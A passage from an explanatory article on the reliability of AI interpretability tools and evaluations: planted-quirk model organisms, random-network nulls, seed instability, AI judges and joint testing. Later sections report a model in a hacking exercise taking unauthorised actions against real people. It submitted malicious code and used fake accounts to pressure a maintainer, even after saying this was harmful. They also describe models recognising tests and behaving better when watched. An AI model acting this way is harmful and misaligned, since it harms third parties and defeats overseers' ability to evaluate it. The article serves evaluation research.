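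Zhong and colleagues then found that, for the logit lens, which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation in scores, and whether the field affected the decision explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% for the field and 56% for its effect on the decision. The logit lens mostly detected that the text mentioned, say, a colour. The social intelligence test that Campbell and Fiske examined had a similar fault.

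Zhong and colleagues treat their negative results as a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits, as *InterpBench* does. The inputs list every relevant field by name, which is a good reason to think the task is easy. It is less certain that the models themselves are easy to interpret.

### Traces of the training

Processing can make a reference serum fail as a substitute for patients' blood, and training can affect a model organism in a similar way. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms whose extra training had focused on one subject. They ran each model organism and the model it was trained from on 10,000 unrelated web texts, then averaged the difference in activations across the texts at each of the first five token positions.

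Those differences contained information about the planted subject, even though the texts had nothing to do with it. One model had been trained on false facts about baking. When the researchers added its difference to its activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced text about baking cakes. An AI investigator with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% without it, even with ten times as many questions.

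Minder and colleagues think the models had overfitted. If every training example is about cakes, a model can do better on them by representing cakes all the time. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no such trace. So a tool that finds a planted behaviour may be detecting the narrow training, and a behaviour acquired naturally might not involve such training.

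### The same behaviour from seven recipes

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training recipes and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Nearly all showed their quirk at a rate within six percentage points of a common reference model's.

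The most realistic recipe used OLMo, a model whose training data are public. The researchers took the stage of its original training in which the model learns to prefer one answer to another, altered some of the data to fit the quirk, and ran that stage again. Models made this way were usually among the hardest to interpret. Otherwise, the ranking of the recipes changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Reshuffling the training data made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the results.

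The largest effect came from *distillation*, which trains a fresh model on the answers of a teacher model that already has the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases with directly trained models and 16.3% with distilled ones. The rate was 5.6% when the teacher had been trained on preferences between answers.

This resembles the commutability test for reference sera. If an assay gives very different readings for sera that contain the same amount of vitamin D, those sera can't all behave like patients' blood. Likewise, these recipes can't all produce models that respond to a tool as natural models do. But Szablewski and colleagues had no equivalent of patients' samples, so they couldn't show which recipe, if any, comes closest.

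Researchers could get such samples for behaviour that is easy to observe. Many chat models flatter their users without anyone having planted the behaviour, and researchers can measure how often by prompting them. They could then apply two tools to these models and to models with planted flattery, and compare how much the tools disagree on each group. As in the difference-in-bias test for sera, neither tool has to be right. Samples of secret behaviour are harder to get, because nobody has a collection of natural models known to have it.

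Two models can mention submarines equally often for different internal reasons. One might represent submarines constantly, and the other only when a war comes up. Different readings for the two models may be correct if the tool is meant to measure what a model represents, and are errors only if it is meant to reveal the behaviour.

Most of the tools also worked best when they could compare a model with its original, untrained version. Model organisms come with such a version, but Szablewski and colleagues point out that many of the most advanced models have no natural equivalent.

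### Damage to the test model

Planting a behaviour can damage a model's other abilities. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checking that the model shows the behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and otherwise resembles the original in its reasoning and activations. They retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method and compared them with the released versions. On a scale where the original model scores 100%, the released versions scored 86% for the quality of their chat answers and 47% for how natural their written reasoning looked. Retraining substantially improved both scores.

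The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose abilities recovered most, so part of its failure in Pando may be due to damaged test models. This weakens the claim that failure on a simple model proves failure on a real one, because a model can be harder to read even when its task is simpler.

Among 19 of the models with harmless quirks, the logit lens also revealed more in those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The correlation is strong but the sample is small, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that lost abilities cause the tool to fail.

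Results from their own test models make a simple rule about the effect of damage less likely. They planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, and had an AI auditor look for the biases in 163 versions of the model. The Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers, revealed more about a racial bias in versions with better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). It revealed less about the gender bias in versions with better chat quality (−0.40). Damage to a model can apparently hide a planted behaviour or make it easier to see.

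### Repairing the test models

The proposed repairs don't all point the same way:

| Repair | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mix unrelated text into the training | Minder and colleagues found that it removed most of the trace | Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect, and Wang and colleagues found less natural reasoning in all six comparisons |
| Train on preferences between answers | Wang and colleagues found that it preserved more medical accuracy than training on model answers | Activation oracles can still read some of these models easily |
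| Distil from a model with the quirk | Szablewski and colleagues found that it made the quirk much harder to detect | Natural behaviours may not be this hard to detect |
| Blend the weights with the original's | Wang and colleagues found that it restored lost abilities | Too much blending removes the behaviour |

Blending uses the formula

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

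For one model with an age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, but at 0.6 and below the bias was too weak to count as planted. Other abilities recovered as q fell, and medical accuracy rose from 82% of the original model's towards 97%.

A harder test is easily mistaken for a more realistic one. A distilled model is a harder test, which helps expose weak tools, but it could be harder than any natural case. Wang and colleagues instead treat similarity to the original model as a sign of realism, but admit that developers could optimise for their measures without making the models more realistic.

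Imperfect test models are still worth using, because nobody can score a tool without knowing what there is to find. Laboratories likewise get some use out of sera of unknown commutability. A tool that fails on compiled networks and on undamaged models from several recipes has little evidence in its favour. When a tool succeeds, testing it on several recipes gives a range of scores instead of a single score that may be too high. Activation oracles averaged 16% on distilled models and 41% on directly trained ones, and the rate for a behaviour that arose naturally could lie between these figures or outside them.

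## Random-network controls and repeatability of tools that read AI models

A neural network stores everything it learns in its weights. Researchers can therefore test a tool by running it on both a trained network and a network of the same design with random weights. This is a null test like the dead salmon scan, but much easier to repeat. If the tool gives similar readings on both networks, those readings are not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

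The test became well known through saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it influences a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues argued that a map is useful for debugging a network only if it depends on the network's weights. For a network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the simplest map is the pair (w₁, w₂), which changes whenever the weights do. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of trained networks, either one layer at a time or cumulatively across layers, and found that some maps still looked plausible.

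Whether a mapping method passes the random-network test depends on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed this with pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape. Two common methods highlighted the object the network had learned to name, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network, so both passed. If a picture contains only one object, a map could outline it whether or not the network has learned anything.

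### Readable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as sums of a few patterns or *features*, have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on random versions of the same models. One version had all its weights replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another kept only the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. A third was the model before training.

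The study sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model described each feature based on the texts that activated it most strongly, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other examples had activated the feature. The score is the probability that this judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped on the largest model and were further apart on small models.

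The random and trained networks had different kinds of features. In one random network, a feature responded to the word "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches or shoes. Another responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. The trained network, by contrast, had a feature that responded to phrases about economic development. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, which helps explain the high scores.

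Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on each token. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 2.1. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, while in random ones it stayed low. High entropy alone is no better a sign than a high score, because features that respond to noise have high entropy too. Only the trained network had features with both.

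### A random network still passes on its input

The "trainers" feature isn't exactly a false positive. The word enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, and random weights usually keep it distinguishable from other words. Suppose the activations are x = Dz + noise, where z records the few features that are active and D turns them into activations. Multiplying by random weights W gives

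Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The same z is present, and the autoencoder only has to learn WD instead of D. It can therefore describe the random network's activations correctly, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned the feature in training.

To test whether an autoencoder produces spurious features, researchers need a control without this inherited structure. Heap and colleagues made one by keeping the trained weights but replacing each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The description scores fell to near chance. The autoencoders were therefore responding to something in the text, even in random networks.

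The right null depends on the claim:

| Null | What a positive reading there means |
|---|---|
| All weights random, real text | The text and the network's design are enough to produce it |
| Trained embeddings, other weights random | The embeddings may already contain the information |
| Trained weights, fresh noise for every token | The tool finds features without consistent input |
| Real activations, shuffled labels (for a probe) | The probe can fit labels that have no connection to the activations |

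### A significance test against random networks

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn the comparison into a significance test:

1. Choose a score for how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Calculate the score for the trained network.
3. Create B null networks of the same design, for example by randomising all the weights.
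4. Run the whole method again on each one, including fitting the probe, and calculate its score.
5. Calculate p = (1 + the number of null networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

They tried this on BERT, an older language model, with 20 random networks. Probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which already contained some geographical information. The final layers of the trained model still did better, so the later layers had added something to what was in the embeddings.

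The sentiment result is weaker than it sounds because the test used only 20 random networks. The smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to reach p < 0.05. If one random network does as well, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. The trained network's advantage also tended to grow in BERT's later layers, which suggests that a larger test might detect it.

Testing many layers raises the same problem as testing many voxels. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers requires a p-value of 0.05/12 or less at each layer, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach. Random networks need no training, but the researcher has to repeat the analysis on every one. For a sparse autoencoder, that means training 239 more autoencoders per layer.

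### Maps flexible enough to fit any network

Causal methods change a network's activations to test what those activations do, so the methods should exclude information that the network contains but doesn't use. In *causal abstraction*, researchers propose an algorithm and check whether the network responds to these changes the way the algorithm would.

A language model given the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this records whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, researchers run it on this text and on another in which the first-named person is the giver. They then copy the part of the activations that supposedly records the order from the second run into the first. If the network uses the algorithm, it should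 now answer "Kristi". The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

To find that part, the researchers first train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as new numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variable. They swap those and then convert all the numbers back into activations. Most studies use only linear maps, which rotate or reflect the activations.

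*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted map can align practically any algorithm with any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer has activations that produce each possible answer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps. Roughly, the map can recover the input from the activations and then supply activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the map, rather than the network, in effect carries out the algorithm.

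Their experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are of the same kind, with the items in both pairs equal or the items in both pairs unequal. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, but a flexible map reached over 80% on a small network with random weights. On the sentences about givers, flexible maps reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights. The 410-million-weight model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training. Linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained model.

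The maps failed when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in the maps' training data. Testing on new names therefore exposes at least this kind of memorisation, which testing only on new sentences with familiar names did not reveal.

Linear maps can mislead researchers, even though restricting researchers to them seems a reasonable precaution. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers who search mainly with linear maps would be unlikely to find one. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), linear maps can also link unrelated features so that together they imitate the proposed variable. In one case, a more flexible linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Researchers should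 therefore report how accuracy changes with the map's flexibility, and how accurate the same kind of map is on random networks.

### Many explanations for the same network

The dead-salmon paper attributes most of these failures to *non-identifiability*, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. Triple collocation has the same problem when only two instruments are available, because different error variances can then produce identical data.

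The best evidence comes from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), which used networks small enough to check nearly every explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits in it that could each compute XOR alone. Each circuit had on average 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, the researchers found 159 ways to locate them in the network, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

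Some of these explanations conflict less than they appear to from the numbers. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any value above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR. If we count only values above 1.5, it computes AND. Both labels fit, but "counts the inputs that are 1" describes the neuron better than either. That description was unavailable because the study allowed only logic gates.

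The 85 circuits may also reflect real redundancy. Several different sets of neurons can each be sufficient, whereas the question of how removing a particular neuron changes the output has only one correct answer. The dead-salmon paper accepts this distinction but adds that even a neuron with a large effect need not be where the mechanism is located, because other parts of the network may be able to do the same job. Similarly, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, this does not show where the network represents each variable.

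It is hard to predict how many circuit interpretations a language model would have. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, but the number fell as a network learned more tasks, at least up to four. Language models are much larger than these networks and also perform many more tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so networks can still have many valid circuits as they get larger.

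These experiments show convincingly that reproducing a network's behaviour is not enough to single out an explanation. They are weaker evidence that this non-identifiability is the common cause of the other failures. The sentiment probes looked impressive because the researcher compared them with guessing instead of with random networks. The researcher could correct that comparison without finding a unique explanation of how BERT processes film reviews.

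The dead-salmon paper recommends stating in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what forms it may take and how to measure its errors. Researchers would then report the whole range of explanations that fit. If all of these explanations predict the same result for a planned change to the model, an engineer can safely ignore the differences between them, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model represents its answer as false may not be able to ignore them.

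### Training the same tool twice

A sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers determined by a *seed*, so training it again with a different seed can produce different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They counted two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between their patterns was at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 46 degrees.

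On average, about 75% of the features in one run had a match in another. About 52% were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. The design of the autoencoder mattered more:

| Type of autoencoder | Stable features | Unstable features | Variation in activations reproduced |
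|---|---|---|---|
| TopK (keeps the 64 strongest features) | 52% | 10% | 89% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 62% | 3% | 88% |
| Original type (penalises total activation) | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |

The most repeatable type was also the least accurate of the three, so choosing a tool by repeatability alone would be a mistake.

Overlap also varies with the size of the autoencoder and of the model it is trained on. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found less overlap in autoencoders with more features, and much less on the 8-billion-weight Llama than on smaller models. Earlier studies had reported over 90% for GPT-2, but with fewer features and a different type of autoencoder. A figure from one model therefore can't be assumed to apply to another.

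An unstable feature, one that appears in some runs but not others, can still reflect real structure in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in the same plane. Many different sets of directions can describe a plane, and each run found a different set. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the other 80 nearly always did. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region of the activations. Researchers can therefore be more confident in the region than in the name of any one feature within it.

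Removing unstable features also damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Descriptions of the unstable features more often referred to fragments of words.

Repeatability also distinguished trained networks from random ones, which description scores failed to do. On a random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the descriptions could still score highly. Agreement between seeds can't reveal errors that come from the training data, however, because all 96 autoencoders were trained on the same text.

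### Changing the data or the model

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found by running a model on chat conversations. The feature failed to generalise when they ran the same model on ordinary web text. An auditor with only the chat data would have had no warning of this.

A changed reading is harder to interpret when the model has been updated, because the change could come from the tool or the model. Refitting the tool doesn't necessarily solve this. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, calls a measurement stable if equally legitimate ways of training the instrument give equivalent values for the same thing. Equal accuracy does not guarantee stability. Two probes that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on 10% of cases if they never err on the same case,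 and they may disagree more on unfamiliar text.

Examiners compare two exam papers by including some of the same questions in both. AI researchers could similarly use the old probe on both versions of a model to read properties that anyone can check from the text, such as its language. If those readings change, the tool probably needs refitting, but readings of a hidden property may have shifted even if these stay the same.

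### Figures to report with a reading

*Measurement Validity*, a website from 2026 with no named author, proposes standards for tools that identify circuits. Scores from two halves of the prompts should have a reliability of at least 0.7, or the 95% interval for the score should be no wider than 0.10. Replacing the circuit's activations with random numbers should also lower the score by more than 0.10. The standards also call for the score on an untrained network, but set no minimum gap for it.

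These thresholds are conventions. By the website's formula, an instrument adds more noise than signal when its reliability is below 0.5, not below 0.7 as the website states. A gap of 0.10 means little if the random results differ from each other by 0.20, so researchers should report the range of those results as well as their average.

The precision of an accuracy estimate also depends on the number of prompts. If a tool is right on 87% of 50 independent prompts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly ±9 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 50)). Narrowing it to ±5 points takes about 174 prompts. This interval doesn't include variation between seeds or sources of text, which researchers have to measure separately.

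A complete report on a probe might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Check | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained network, 174 new prompts | 87% (95% interval 82–92%) |
| Same prompts, five training seeds | 84–88% |
| Same prompts, 20 random networks | 61–70% |
| Prompts from another source | 74% |

Here the seed makes little difference, but a probe can reach much of the same accuracy on an untrained network. The probe's accuracy also falls by 13 points on unfamiliar text, so a reader who saw only the first row would expect it to work much better on such text than it does.

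## Comparing tools and laboratories on the same AI model

A laboratory can run all of these checks alone, so they don't show whether another laboratory or another tool would reach the same conclusion. AI models should make that comparison easier than thermometers or reference sera do. Anyone with a model's weights can copy it exactly, so a round-robin test has no variation between samples. Two laboratories that give the model the same input will record the same activations, apart from rounding. Researchers can also change one part of the model or its input and run it again, which they can't do with a patient's brain.

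Some variation remains even when laboratories test the same model, because models usually choose each token partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how much. Many models now work as *agents*, which carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, and their results also depend on the software around them. Outsiders often can't get the weights of the most advanced models.

### A joint test of two agents

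Government institutes that test AI have formed an international network and run joint exercises. *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the third and largest. The other participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission. The participants mainly wanted to learn how the choice of method affects the results.

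Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents in nine languages, two others judged their actions, and people then labelled the same runs. In one task, the agent had to post messages from a file, one of which contained a password. The agent passed if it left out the password or asked the user first.

Under the scoring rules in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent failed even a harmless task if it couldn't operate the tools, so a low pass rate can indicate incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour. The agents passed about 40% of the time in English. The exercise had about 1,500 tasks, but these were roughly 160 originals and their translations, so a badly written task could distort the results in all nine languages.

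The British institute led the part on hacking. Institutes from the UK, Australia and the EU ran two openly available models on the same exercises. They all started with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then varied different settings. A higher temperature made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes.

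Faults in the virtual computers may have mattered more. The models ran into them on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI notes that the tasks were still solvable in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the success rates. Three laboratories using the same faulty computers could agree closely on a figure that is too low.

### How far to trust AI judges

People can't read every transcript, so testers increasingly use one model to judge another. In the joint exercise, one judge model's labels differed from the human labels in about 23% of cases and the other's in about 28%. In most languages the judge models were more lenient than the people. UK AISI concluded that the judge models couldn't yet reliably replace human evaluators, though they date from before 2026 and newer ones may do better.

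A disagreement of 28% is worse than it sounds. One of the two agents passed no more than about 35% of its tasks in any language. A judge that marked every one of this agent's runs as a failure, without reading any, would therefore disagree with people in only about 35% of cases at most. *Cohen's kappa* allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

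If people pass 40% of runs and a judge passes 50%, they would agree on 50% of runs by chance (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5). If they actually agree on 77%, kappa is (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The human labels were not an independent check either because, according to Seah and colleagues, the people labelling the runs could consult the judges' verdicts. If some of them followed a judge when in doubt, the real disagreement was larger. People also differ among themselves. After a further joint test on data leaks, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) warn that human and automated evaluations may disagree because opinions about a task differ.

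With three judges, researchers can estimate each one's accuracy without any correct answers, much as triple collocation does for satellites. Assume that the judges' mistakes are independent and that each judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe runs. If judge i is right with probability pᵢ, write cᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

2 × agreement between 1 and 2 − 1 = c₁c₂.

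Writing A₁₂ for the left-hand side, and likewise for the other pairs,

c₁ = √(A₁₂A₁₃ / A₂₃).

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of runs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The A's are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so c₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. Judges 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time.

Now suppose judges 2 and 3 are versions of one model. They are as accurate as before, but they make many of the same mistakes and agree on 80% of runs:

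| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate if mistakes are independent | Estimate if 2 and 3 share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The best judge now appears to be the worst. The joint exercise would also violate the other assumption, that each judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe runs, because lenient judges make more mistakes on unsafe ones. Hui and Walter's method for diagnostic tests allows for this difference, but it still requires the judges' mistakes to be independent of one another.

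Social scientists who use language models to label texts often check the labels against something equally uncertain. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) found 50 such tasks in leading journals. For 16 of them, researchers compared the model's labels with those of another computer method. Eight of the 16 used an off-the-shelf tool, and in six of those eight nobody had checked the tool on the task. For another eight of the 50, researchers reported no validation. Agreement with an unchecked tool is weak evidence that the labels are correct, and weaker still if the tool is another language model trained on much of the same text.

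### One incident, two investigations

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it. AISI and Anthropic then both investigated.

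A model can be rerun, so in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it about the situation.

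After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. But it kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" also added, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3–31%).

Questioning a model and observing its behavior are two ways to predict how it will treat people, and here they gave opposite results. A laboratory that had only asked questions would have thought Mythos 5 much safer than it was. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models tested often attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

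AISI and Anthropic each describe the other's investigation as independent, but they worked closely together and discussed their findings along the way. Sealing the results, as other round-robin tests do, would have prevented this. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested. The agreement about Mythos 5 would be stronger evidence if the two had reached it separately. Their disagreement is harder to dismiss because it remained after they had discussed their findings.

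### A second organisation reads the evidence

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has checked Anthropic's conclusions in another way. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that goes against what their developers intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

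The METR reviewers saw an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it redacted nothing. The reviewers worked from the report alone, so their review resembles the brain-imaging study in which 70 teams analysed the same scans. It can find faults in the reasoning, but a fault in Anthropic's original tests would affect METR's conclusion too.

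METR had more access when it reviewed another section of the report, on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Other people can't fully check this judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations.

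Involving a second organisation can expose errors before that organisation has checked anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff later found transcripts the search had missed, but only because they were collecting material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

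METR also examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Using one evaluator makes the companies easier to compare, but any blind spot METR has would affect the results for all four. Several organisations would have to examine the same model separately to estimate how much the results depend on the evaluator.

### Comparing tools that read activations

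Studies of the same model's internals can conflict. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of one mechanism in a neural network. A third paper showed that both were partly right, but that their different methods made the results impossible to compare directly.

Small choices are enough to cause such a conflict. In *activation patching*, researchers copy one part's activations from a run on an original text into a run on an altered one, as in tests of causal abstraction, and calculate

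effect of the part = measure after copying − measure before copying.

Two laboratories can both calculate correctly and still disagree about which part of a model matters more, because they define the effect differently. In the sentence about Juana, Kristi and the mango, suppose the model's only options in the altered run are "Juana" with a score of 0, "Kristi" with 0 and "her" with 2. Copying part A raises Juana's score by 1, while copying part B lowers Kristi's by 1.5. A laboratory that measures the difference between the two names' scores will find B more important (1.5 against 1.0). A laboratory that measures the probability of "Juana", which is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over the options, will find A more important, because A raises that probability from 11% to 24% and B raises it only to 12%.

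Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could add replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time. Guidelines would gradually emerge from these contributions. They also want a system that records which experiments each claim depends on, so that three papers relying on one faulty experiment would no longer look like three independent confirmations. But common guidelines could also create shared errors. If everyone measured the difference in scores, the conflict in the example would disappear even if no one had shown that this was the right measure. Lan and colleagues warn against treating guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct.

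AuditBench and Pando have already compared several internal tools on the same models, whose planted behaviours or decision rules the researchers knew. On a model with unknown behaviour, agreement between tools is harder to interpret because they have so much in common:

| What the tools share | What their agreement could hide | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the same prompts | A pattern found only in those prompts | Use prompts from another source |
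| Training text | A concept that is rare or distorted in that text | Train one of the tools on different text |
| A model that names or scores the findings | The same wrong name for different patterns | Use another developer's model and some human labels |
| Recognisable test conditions | Behaviour that the model shows only in tests | Compare with records of ordinary use |

An autoencoder and a probe work in different ways, but if the same language model judges whether each one's output shows deception, its mistakes can make the two verdicts agree.

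### Models that recognise a test

A test is weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model detects the test and behaves differently. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four models could tell tests from real use. UK AISI later found that two newer Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, made no unprompted attempts to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they had detected the test.

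Recognition has since become very common. In AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs in which it suspects a test and in 20% of the others. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will observe

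0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% = 1.8%.

In ordinary use, where the model might rarely suspect a test, the rate could be close to 20%. Ten laboratories with equally recognisable tests would all report about 1.8%, with only chance variation between them. The model's recognition of the tests is then an error they all share, like the uncorrected fibre stiffness in some measurements of G.

The error may also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model behaves worse because it thinks nobody real will suffer. Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated and used this to justify the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues write that suspecting an alignment evaluation, by contrast, generally leads models not to attack, and that this may partly explain why Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did better than earlier models. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident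 because it recognised the simulation too often.

They still advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously when a model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, because Mythos 5 said that real people on the internet were part of a simulation.

### Whether reading the internals avoids the problem

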